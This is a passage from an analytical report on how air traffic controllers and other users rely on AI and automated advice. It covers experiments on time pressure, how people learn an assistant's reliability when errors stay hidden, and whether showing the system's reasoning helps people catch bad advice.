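Tatasciore and Loft used a task closer to a controller's in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing them more of the system's reasoning improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from having less time.

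*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell under time pressure because participants detected fewer of the system's errors. In a companion experiment with a similar task, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the recommender was wrong a quarter of the time. If the time-pressure experiment used a similar error rate, participants had far more bad advice to catch than a controller should see from an assistant in service.

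The order in which people see the advice matters too. Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Some saw the AI's recommendation before answering, and others saw it after giving their own answer. In an experiment with 316 participants, time pressure made people who saw the advice first accept more wrong recommendations. It also made them faster than people in the other conditions.

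In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) also collected people's own answers before showing them any advice. Their 129 participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

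| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | about 68% | about 66% | about 63% |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 79.8% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Answers changed | 14.8% | 17.0% | 17.7% |

The aid helped most under the shortest time limit, and people also changed their answers more often. Most of this increase, which the title calls greater reliance, probably arose because people who saw the faces for two seconds made more mistakes at first. They therefore disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. They changed about 48 answers for every 100 wrong first answers, compared with 46 among people who had ten seconds, so they seem to have been only slightly more willing to defer.

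The participants should have been much more willing to follow the system's advice. Anyone who copied it every time would have scored 92.3%, about 13 to 15 points higher than the participants did. Most of their mistakes therefore came from relying on the system too little.

When the system was wrong, though, its advice lowered accuracy by 31% of the original level with a ten-second limit and by 44% with a two-second limit. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors under each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

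In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people under time pressure switched from a wrong answer to right advice less often, and from a right answer to wrong advice more often. The paper attributes this to stress that made participants rely more on the AI. But greater reliance alone should also have increased the switches to right advice. It seems more likely that people became less able to tell good advice from bad.

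### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most of these participants were novices. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model. Each time, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

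The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 cases, an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The study's often-quoted 7% rate of automation bias is these 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates made with AI. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the share of correct judgements that became wrong after wrong advice must be higher. However, the two estimates were made two weeks apart, and some experts might have changed their minds without any AI.

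Time pressure did not change the number of such cases, which was 19 both with the countdown and without it. But these estimates missed the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. This may be right, but the errors varied so much within each group that the eight-point gap could well be due to chance.

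There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the AI's estimate when rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. Its weight grew under the countdown but remained slightly smaller.

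The AI did more good than these errors suggest. It cut the average error in experts' estimates from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they had time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they were rushed. But of the 67 times that someone crossed the 25% line to follow the AI, only 29 were corrections. An assistant can improve the average answer and still do net harm at the point where a decision changes, and that point matters most to a controller, who must keep aircraft five miles apart.

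### Too busy, with no deadline

Controllers often have plenty of time for each advisory but too many other things to do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this problem for the US Army in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen active-duty aviators did four tasks at once in a simulator, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of the tasks to automation, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped.

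The aviators used the automation about as much in trials where it was 70% reliable as in trials where it was 90% reliable. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Their answers to two trust questionnaires did not predict what they did. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept watching it.

The sample of 17 was small, and each trial lasted only about five minutes, which gave the aviators little chance to notice the difference in reliability. They may also have reasonably considered 70% reliability good enough for a job they had no time to do well themselves. Still, it should worry control room managers that the aviators' workload affected whether they accepted help, while the quality of the help apparently made no difference.

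In a study by Boussemart and colleagues, sixteen participants, mostly from MIT, matched missiles to missions in a simulated planning task. They could ask the computer for a workable but imperfect plan. In one scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with ninety seconds left. The odds of using the computer doubled, and overall performance did not decline. Because the orders changed as well as the time available, the deadline may not fully explain these results.

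The interviews with participants are more informative than the averages. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it at all because they expected to do better by hand. The participant with the best result under pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then changed a pair of assignments. Time pressure can evidently cause disuse too, especially if people have to make a separate decision to use the assistant.

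Salatino and colleagues tested whether time pressure affects moral decisions by giving 36 military cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes, with and without AI advice. Participants felt less responsible when they had advice, and slightly less responsible under the shorter limit. The time limit had no reported effect on how often they attacked, but attack rates, like acceptance rates, can't show whether participants relied on good or bad advice.

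### When haste helps

In 2009, Stephen Rice and David Keller reported that time pressure could improve results. As Tunstall and Rice (2013) describe the study in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry followed it and did at least as well as the aid.

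Time pressure can improve decisions made with an excellent aid by stopping people from second-guessing it. Because such an aid is right so often, people who overrule it will mostly do so when it is right. Something similar can happen without any aid. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people under time pressure chose the likelier outcome more often and so predicted better.

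Suppose that with plenty of time people overrule 15% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, but in a hurry they overrule only 4% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice. Suppose also that when they overrule wrong advice, they always reach the right answer.

| | Correct with time to check | Correct in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right 95% of the time | 83% | 92% |
| Aid right 70% of the time | 75% | 70% |

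Depending more on the aid under time pressure helps with one aid and hurts with the other. Here, time pressure makes no difference to results when the aid is right about 78% of the time. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that time pressure made people depend more on an aid in a simulated search for targets from a drone, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

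But the table counts every mistake equally. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, time pressure reduces total harm only when the aid is right more than about 97% of the time, so an aid that is right 95% of the time is no longer good enough. Laboratory scores that treat the two errors alike will therefore make time pressure look safer than it would be in a control room where a wrong advisory could cause a collision.

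Later experiments narrowed the claim further. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped much less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people didn't need the aid. Rieger and Manzey (2020) found no benefit in two luggage-screening experiments, which compared time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds and used aids of high and low reliability. Pressure hurt people with an aid as much as people without one if the advice came before they inspected the bag, but it hurt only people without an aid if the advice came afterwards. Even so, human and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

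Rieger and colleagues suggest reasons why the results of their mouse-search experiment differed from Rice's. The earlier studies set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid. In the mouse-search experiment, the aid was only 85% reliable, and the task was easy enough for people to do slightly better without it. These explanations fit the results fairly well, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it isn't yet clear which difference matters most.

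Haste therefore seems to help only when the aid is clearly better than the person, the person can't do the task well in the time available, and accepting bad advice is not much worse than rejecting good advice. Collision avoidance may meet these conditions, but a routine en-route conflict probably doesn't, because an experienced controller can solve it unaided.

Some researchers treat the narrower claim, that time pressure increases reliance, as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools and tests it by checking that programmers given one hour score higher than those given four. That test depends on time pressure always increasing reliance, but pressure did not increase reliance in the mouse-search experiment.

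Habits formed under time pressure can also last. In Rice, Keller and colleagues' *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (2010), 72 students worked with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had to hurry in the first session kept following it in the second, even when they had more time, and did just as well. In an experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues likewise found that behaviour changed when pressure began and stayed much the same after it ended. A controller who stops checking advice during a storm might therefore not start again afterwards, which saves time but is risky if the assistant becomes less reliable.

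### Students, pathologists and controllers

None of these experiments tested working air traffic controllers. People of all kinds search less when they have less time, so controllers almost certainly do too. It is far less certain how much more they would follow an assistant under time pressure.

Expertise should make controllers less reliant on an AI assistant. In the pathology experiment, people relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone. Neerincx and colleagues also point out that experienced people in fast-changing situations often develop rules of thumb that lead to good decisions. A controller who glances at only one thing may therefore have picked the right thing, whereas a student who glances at one corner of an X-ray has only an hour's practice to go on.

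A controller has usually been watching the traffic before an advisory arrives, whereas participants in most of these experiments came to each problem with no background. If the controller has already noticed the conflict, the situation resembles the experiments where people answered before seeing the advice, which had more encouraging results. If the assistant finds the conflict first, its advice anchors the controller's judgement. Assistants that detect conflicts earlier than people can will therefore tend to create this less favourable situation, although early warning also gives the controller more time.

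Pathologists are experts, but a ten-second countdown does not closely resemble the pressure they work under. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and they suspect that participants took less care than they would with patients. Controllers face both a queue and a deadline for each conflict. The Army experiment reproduces the queue best, but its aviators decided whether to hand over a task, not whether a particular piece of advice was right.

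Laboratory studies also don't reproduce the stakes. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice when their payments were at risk. A controller has far more to lose and might want to slow down even more, but with only three minutes available and a busy frequency, any extra time spent on one advisory takes time away from other aircraft.

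## How controllers learn an assistant's reliability, and why errors go unseen

A controller who can check only some advisories needs to know roughly how often the assistant is wrong, and in what kinds of cases. The manufacturer may supply an error rate, but controllers mostly form their own estimate from what happens after they take the advice. This works well if they find out whether the advice was right, but in live operations they often don't.

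### Learning from one outcome at a time

The simplest account of such learning is the delta rule, which psychologists apply to many kinds of learning from experience. After each outcome, the learner moves the old estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

R(next) = R + α(outcome − R)

Here R is the controller's estimate of the assistant's reliability. The outcome is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α, the learning rate, determines how far the estimate moves. Suppose R is 0.98 and α is 0.1. One wrong advisory lowers the estimate by 0.1 × 0.98, to about 0.88. Each correct advisory then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so it takes 17 in a row to return to 0.98.

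The rule treats successes and errors alike, so it isn't unfair to machines. If a controller expects the assistant to be right 98% of the time, another success raises the estimate by only 0.002. An error lowers it by 0.098, or 49 times as much, because an error is much further from what the controller expected.

The rule also gives older outcomes less weight. With α at 0.1, an outcome from seven advisories ago counts about half as much as the latest one. This helps the estimate keep up with changes in the assistant's reliability, but it also makes the estimate jumpy. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the estimate will typically be off by about five percentage points, so the controller can't tell this assistant from one that is right 98% of the time. Lowering α to 0.01 cuts the typical error to about 1.5 points, but then the controller needs about 70 advisories to register half of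 a real change.

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues published experiments in 2022 that tracked this learning. Students classified vessels on a sea chart, saw an automated recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. After every vessel, they estimated the chance that the next recommendation would be right. In seven of the eight conditions the reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% for 40 vessels and then back again. On average, the estimates moved in the right direction but late, and they never fully caught up with the actual reliability. The most recent outcome had a large effect on the estimates.

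A later reanalysis fitted seven models of learning, and one with no learning, to the estimates of 240 of these students. A two-kernel delta rule fitted best overall and in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes quickly, and uses the slow one unless the two are too far apart.

In an invented example, a person keeps a slow and a fast estimate of the assistant's reliability, with learning rates of 0.02 and 0.3. Both start at 0.95, and the person uses the slow one unless the gap between them exceeds 0.2. One error lowers the fast estimate to 0.67 and the slow one to 0.93, so the person switches to 0.67. A success then raises the fast estimate to 0.77, which is close enough to the slow one that the person returns to 0.93. A second error instead of that success would have lowered the estimate in use to 0.47. Trust therefore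 drops briefly after a single failure and for longer after a cluster of failures.

The averages don't show how widely the students differed. For 83% of them, one model clearly fitted best, but the best model often differed between students. One of the two delta rules fitted best for only 26% to 61% of these students, depending on the condition. Others seemed to keep an estimate until it was clearly wrong and then change it abruptly. Between 7% and 47% apparently didn't learn at all, especially where reliability had dipped only from 90% to 70%, though some of them may just have been bored. A model that gave every past outcome equal weight, which would be sensible if reliability never changed, fitted best for at most 9%.

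Two controllers on the same shift could therefore see the same advisories and form quite different estimates of the assistant's reliability. A drop from 98% to 95% reliability also gives them a much weaker signal than these students had.

### Errors that leave no trace

The students also had only one task and saw the right answer every time, whereas a controller seldom sees it. Acting on an advisory can remove the evidence of whether it was right, as the turn did for the two crossing airliners. Safety margins also hide errors, because nobody investigates when an advisory that should have given seven miles of separation gives five and a half. Sometimes an error causes trouble half an hour later, on another controller's screen.

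Suppose that 5% of advisories are wrong, that the controller checks 10% of all advisories at random, and that a check catches 80% of errors. Suppose also that one in ten uncaught errors later shows up in the results. Out of 1,000 advisories, 50 are wrong. The controller checks five of those and catches four. Of the other 46, between four and five show up in the results.

| Per 1,000 advisories | Controller checks 10% | Controller checks 2% |
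|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Caught by a check | 4 | 0.8 |
| Show up in the results | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Never noticed | 41.4 | 44.3 |
| Error rate the controller sees | about 0.9% | about 0.6% |

A controller who assumes that advisories are correct unless they notice an error believes that the assistant is wrong less than once in 100 advisories, when it is actually wrong once in 20. If the controller checks less, they notice fewer errors, and the assistant seems even more reliable.

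To estimate the assistant's error rate, a controller should divide the errors found by the number of advisories checked, not by all advisories received. Four errors in 100 checked advisories is a rate of 4%, or 5% after allowing for errors the checks miss, which is the true rate. An unchecked advisory that passes without incident is almost no evidence of reliability. When time is short, the controller should check the riskiest advisories first, but their error rate will overstate the rate for the rest. Checking only 2% of 1,000 advisories also gives just 20 checks, with a 44% chance that they find no errors.

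Rejected advice is even harder to learn from, because nobody sees what it would have achieved. If a controller stops using the assistant after two early failures, they see no new outcomes and their estimate of its reliability doesn't change. Under-trust can therefore go uncorrected for years, whereas over-trust may lead to a visible error.

### People with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested what happens when people never learn the answers. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then got advice from a language model on five of them. Half the students discussed the questions with the model, and the other half saw only its answer. On the first four questions, the model gave either all right answers or all wrong ones. On the fifth, it contradicted a correct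 answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of.

| Students who gave up the right answer after a discussion | Told the answers as they went | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Adviser had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers trusted the two advisers very differently. Those who didn't were, if anything, more easily persuaded by the adviser that was always wrong, although the difference could be due to chance.

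The 67% figure also suggests a limit to feedback. These students had correctly learned that their adviser was reliable, and two thirds of them then abandoned a right answer on its advice. People can learn from a good record how far to trust an adviser in general, but they learn very little about which advisory is wrong. Feedback on outcomes can therefore improve calibration without improving resolution.

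Jones and colleagues found that people's reliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to start out wary and build up trust. A controller who starts with too much trust in a new assistant and then gets no feedback would have no reason to lower it.

Knowledge of the subject can partly replace feedback. In the first conversations of the two earlier experiments, before the model had any record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. The truth had this advantage only on questions where the students felt sure of themselves. Controllers know far more about traffic than these students knew about physics puzzles, and should notice more bad advice without feedback. The advisers were also always right or always wrong, so the students without feedback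 missed a far larger difference than a controller is likely to face.

Feedback can also reduce under-trust. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Without an aid, the students did worse than the 90% aid but better than the 70% one. All the students practised with feedback, and half continued to receive it for another 200 decisions.

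When students used the better aid, feedback raised their sensitivity (their ability to tell faulty products from good ones) from 2.0 to 2.5. The aid alone would have scored 2.6. Without feedback, students did barely better with the aid than without it, because they overruled good advice too often.

With the poorer aid, students scored 1.6 with or without feedback, compared with 1.8 when working alone. They should have ignored the aid, but they didn't learn to from 200 rounds of feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate who ought to have some say. The feedback may also have been too indirect, because it showed students whether their own decision was right and they had to work out what this implied about the aid. Feedback on how well their trust matched the aid's record, which some training provides, might have helped more.

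### How checking can fall away

When errors are hidden, sensible reasoning can lead a controller to stop checking. With the values used earlier for the careful check, checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.87% of advisories are wrong. The controller who checks one advisory in ten sees an error rate of 0.86%, just under that threshold, and so would stop. But the true rate is 5%, at which each check prevents an expected loss of 40 and causes a loss of about 7.

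Once the controller stops checking, the error rate they see falls to 0.5%, which seems to confirm the decision to stop. This can happen even to a diligent and careful controller.

A visible failure can interrupt the spiral and even reverse it. Under the delta rule with α at 0.1, one error lowers the estimate from 99.5% to just under 90%. The controller would then need 24 successes in a row, which take 16 minutes at 90 advisories an hour, before checking no longer seemed worthwhile. If the controller checks all 24 advisories, there is a 62% chance of catching another error, which would prolong the checking. But the reversal cannot start without a visible failure, and that failure may be the accident that the checks were meant to prevent.

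Manzey and colleagues proposed a similar pair of feedback loops, in which good advice slowly builds trust and reduces checking, while failures quickly lower trust and increase checking. They tested this on 88 engineering students, using the simulated life-support system described earlier. Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them received one at the end, after either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

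As predicted, trust rose with each block of correct diagnoses, fell sharply after a single false one, and took about 20 correct ones to recover. The delta-rule example gave 17, but that figure depends on the learning rate (a rate of 0.2 would have given 11, and 0.05 would have given 25), so the close match means little.

How much students checked the aid's diagnoses did not follow how much they trusted it. Students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% among those who hadn't, and neither figure fell significantly during the session. The early failure seems to have created a habit of checking that lasted longer than the distrust. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen it fail earlier followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't.

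A longer run of good advice did not make students more likely to follow a false diagnosis either. Among those with no early failure, six of 22 followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after 20. The numbers are small, but a spiral would have produced the opposite pattern. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, students did check less over time, but they dropped the readings that were helpful but not necessary, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than like complacency.

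The laboratory evidence supports the loops for trust, but only weakly for checking. It is weak evidence against the spiral because these students had excellent feedback. If they ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red. Even the longest sessions included only about two hours of work with the aid, whereas controllers use a system for years. Nobody seems to have tested what people do over months when most errors stay hidden.

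The same experiment showed that errors can also go unseen when people check. Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis at the end, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it. The experimenters stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five answered incorrectly, and three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the false diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. A check like this harms learning more than no check, because the person remembers the advice as checked and correct. The assumption that checks catch 80% of errors may therefore be too high for a tired controller who has seen nothing wrong all week.

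### What a clean record proves

Even when checks are thorough, it takes many of them to show that an assistant is reliable, as the earlier figure of 352 clean drafts suggested. If the assistant were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of 300 verified successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so at 95% confidence this record rules out only error rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest error rate a clean record allows is three divided by the number of verified successes, so it would take about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If each check catches only 80% of errors, 300 clean checks allow a rate of up to 1.25%.

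Advisories that caused no trouble are much weaker evidence of reliability than advisories verified as correct, though 300 of either feel to the controller like 300 good advisories. If 5% of advisories are wrong, the chance of 300 verified successes in a row is about two in ten million. But a controller who checks one advisory in ten has about a 7% chance of getting through 300 without noticing an error, and one who checks one in fifty has an 18% chance.

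A record also describes only the software and conditions that produced it. If 3,000 verified successes are followed by a software update and then 60 more successes, the last 60 alone are consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%. The older record is still relevant, since most of the program is probably the same, but how relevant depends on what the update changed, which controllers can rarely know. Retraining a learned model to fix one fault can change its advice in unrelated cases.

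New conditions have the same effect, but nobody announces them. If only ten of the 3,000 advisories came during thunderstorms, those ten are compatible with an error rate of 26% in storms.

The delta rule can't account for news of an update to the assistant, because it revises its estimate of reliability only after an outcome. But a controller who is told about the update can decide to distrust the old record and check more for a while.

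### The controller's picture of the assistant

Safety engineers have a general way of describing this problem, called system-theoretic process analysis, which *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies to AI. The method treats an operation as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process based on an internal picture of it, called the process model, and feedback from the process keeps that picture accurate. Analysts look for ways a loop can lead to harm, including missing feedback and a process model that has become wrong.

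A controller with an assistant needs two such pictures, one of the traffic and one of the assistant. Radar refreshes the picture of the traffic every few seconds, so a false belief about an aircraft's position doesn't last long, but nothing comparable refreshes the picture of the assistant. Controllers can also lack feedback about what an automated system has just done, as happened before the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002.

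On this view, a controller misjudges an assistant's reliability because feedback is missing, and urging the controller to be more vigilant doesn't provide it. Somebody else has to find out which advisories were wrong and tell the people who acted on them.

### Controllers who know their tools

Fieldwork gives a more encouraging picture. Procter and Rouncefield (2025, *Trustworthy AI*) watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and recorded discussions with 12 controllers. The controllers described where their tools fail. One said of a tool that was right about 90% of the time, "We just know about its weakness", and then described situations that called for more caution. Another said that at least half the conflicts a tool flagged for a climbing aircraft were never real, and that the skill lay in weeding those out.

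Procter and Rouncefield say that trust has contours, meaning that people trust a tool more for some parts of its work than for others. In this report's terms, this is resolution, and the controllers seem to have plenty of it. They acquire it partly from colleagues. British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts for long periods, and members pass on tips and discuss why a colleague did something. Different watches end up using the same equipment somewhat differently.

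A later paper from the same project, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), adds that controllers compare one tool with another when in doubt and use what they know of how a tool works. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. Comparing tools is a quick check that doesn't require waiting for an outcome.

Sharing cases helps with part of the hidden-error problem. If 20 controllers in the earlier example each handle 1,000 advisories and pool the errors they notice, they have about 172 errors to learn from instead of eight or nine each, which is enough to reveal a pattern such as trouble with climbing aircraft. The error rate they see is still 0.9%, because the number of advisories grows in proportion to the number of errors. A watch could therefore have a good idea of where an assistant fails and still badly underestimate how often. One alarming story may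 also make a whole watch distrust advice that is usually sound.

This kind of study can show what controllers do and what kinds of knowledge they use, which a questionnaire about trust would not have uncovered. It can't show how accurate that knowledge is. The figure of 90% is one controller's impression, and the papers don't compare it with a log of the tool's performance. An observer in the room will also tend to miss the errors that the controllers miss. The 12 controllers agreed to talk about their work, so they may be more thoughtful about it than most.

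The tools were also easier to learn about than an assistant that recommends actions. If a tool predicts a conflict but the controller can see that one aircraft will level off well below the other, the error is obvious within seconds. Once a pilot has made a recommended turn, the controller can't check the advice in this way. The British controllers had also had time to learn their tools, whereas the makers of an AI assistant may replace the model several times a year.

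American radar records support the view that controllers cope well with unreliable tools. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres were nuisances. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts, 47% of which were false, to see whether frequent false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones. Controllers in facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert and no slower to respond to it. The study compared only five facilities, so it might not have detected a modest effect.

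Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers had often acted before the alert came. They had already seen the conflict while watching the traffic, so false alerts did little harm and true ones added no new information. This may be the main reason working controllers know their tools so well. Someone who has already assessed the traffic can tell at once, with no extra effort, whether an alert is right. Controllers can't check alerts this way when an assistant finds the conflict first.

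## What the controller can see of the assistant's reasoning

The usual remedy for this is transparency: letting the controller see what the assistant is doing, why, and what its limits are. In experiments, more transparent displays have mostly helped people accept good advice. It is much less clear that they help people catch bad advice, partly because the assistant gave no bad advice in several of the studies that most resembled real control rooms.

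### What, why and where it may fail

For the two crossing airliners, a display could draw the northbound aircraft's new track and list the data the assistant used. If the list lacks the climb that the controller approved by voice ten seconds ago, the controller can see that the advice is out of date. But the track looks equally definite on a radar screen whether the projection is good or poor.

The display could also show why the assistant recommends a left turn, for example because a right turn would pass too close to a third aircraft. The controller can confirm this at a glance. But the reason can be true and the advice still bad, for example if the assistant's data doesn't include a thunderstorm on the left. With some learned models, a separate method produces the displayed reason afterwards by approximating the model's behaviour. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues point out in *Unveiling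 the hidden layer* that such explanations can be incomplete or even misleading.

Finally, the display could warn the controller where the assistant may fail, for example by noting that it receives no weather data. This tells the controller what to check. However, people soon stop reading a warning that appears on every advisory, and they may assume that an advisory without a warning is sure to be right.

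An explanation helps the controller judge whether advice is right only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose that 90% of advisories are right, and that the controller finds the explanation convincing for 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the advice is right to about 96%. An unconvincing one lowers it to 43%, which is a good reason to check. But if the explanations for wrong advice are also convincing 95% of the time, the chance stays at 90% whether or not the controller finds the explanation convincing, though reading it may still make the controller more confident.

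### More accurate use, mostly of good advice

Loft, Tatasciore and colleagues have tested transparency in a series of experiments with an automated recommender and the uninhabited-vehicle task described earlier. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each made 200 choices, with up to 25 seconds for each. The less transparent display showed the recommender's weights for travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more transparent display also showed the conditions included in its calculations, such as rain, and their expected effect on each vehicle. With the more transparent display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the recommender more.

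The faster decisions are encouraging, because extra information could easily have slowed people down. In two earlier experiments from the series, though, people improved more at accepting right advice than at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree in general. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people less able to tell right advice from wrong.

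A fuller display that makes a controller more inclined to agree can be helpful with a good assistant and slightly harmful with a poor one. Suppose it leads the controller to accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice and 2 points more of the wrong advice. With the penalties used earlier, 1000 for acting on wrong advice and 40 for rejecting right advice, the display lowers the average penalty per advisory by about 1.6 if 2% of advisories are wrong, but raises it by 0.2 if 10% are wrong.

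In another experiment, by Gegoff and colleagues in 2023, participants knew beforehand how reliable the recommender would be. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they expected the recommender to be unreliable, but not when they expected it to be reliable, perhaps because they didn't look closely enough. Controllers will mostly expect their assistant to be reliable, so transparency may not help them reject its wrong advice.

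People could choose how much of the assistant's reasoning to see, so that they spend time on explanations only when they need them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult to them. The mission's risk did not affect their choice. Having the choice did not make them use the advice more accurately than a fixed display did.

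People have to choose before they know whether the advice is wrong, and a mission can seem easy because the person and the recommender have overlooked the same thing.

The fuller display, when fixed, did not improve accuracy in these two experiments either, although it made decisions faster. Tatasciore and colleagues still found that transparency improved accuracy and reduced workload when they pooled the group's results to date. The benefit is therefore probably real but too small to appear in every experiment.

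The benefit of the fuller display may also be smaller in a control room. In the vehicle task, the screen shows all the information needed to find the right answer, and the fuller display helps people to put it together. A controller's assistant will often be wrong because it never received some information, such as a report of a thunderstorm, and an account of its calculations will not include that information.

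### Pilots who checked less

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers and divert six aircraft to new airports under time pressure in each scenario. A NASA planning system recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. One display gave only the recommendation, a second added the estimated chance of landing at the first attempt, and a third also gave the reasons for that estimate. With all three displays, pilots could open the weather reports and approach charts behind the recommendation, or ask about other airports.

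The pilots trusted the planner more as transparency increased. They also checked less, as these shares of diversions show. "Low risk" means the planner estimated the chance of landing at 80% or more, and "high risk" means it estimated 40% to 65%.

| | Recommendation only | With the landing estimate, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or charts, low risk | 62–65% | 28–34% |
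| Checked the weather or charts, high risk | 62–65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other options, low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other options, high risk | 73% | 76–78% |

Checking less did no harm here because the planner always recommended the best airport it could find. The pilots could not tell this from the display. The planner calculates the landing estimate from the same data as the recommendation, so if it had used an old weather report, both would have been wrong and the display would have looked just as reassuring. A pilot who skips the weather report because the estimate looks good is skipping the check most likely to expose that error.

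The pilots mostly moved on when the planner had found a safe option and kept looking for something better when it had not. This was one sensible way to ration their effort, but a low landing estimate shows that the aircraft is in a bad situation, not that the advice is wrong.

The drop in checking was therefore harmless, but the experiment doesn't show that it was justified. To justify it, somebody would have to compare the planner's estimates with the outcomes of real flights and tell the pilots how well they matched.

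Pilots did not clearly check more or less when they were given reasons as well as the estimate, although trust was highest when they had both. The paper also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often as transparency rose, but this difference was not statistically significant. They followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations in every condition.

### Explanations for wrong advice

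Matschak and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer, but they never learned the right answers. The AI had been right 98% of the time, but the researchers tampered with its inputs to make half of its verdicts wrong. About half of the participants also saw how features of the car had influenced the verdict.

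Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice about once on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. They would therefore have done better to ignore the AI, which was no more accurate than a coin toss.

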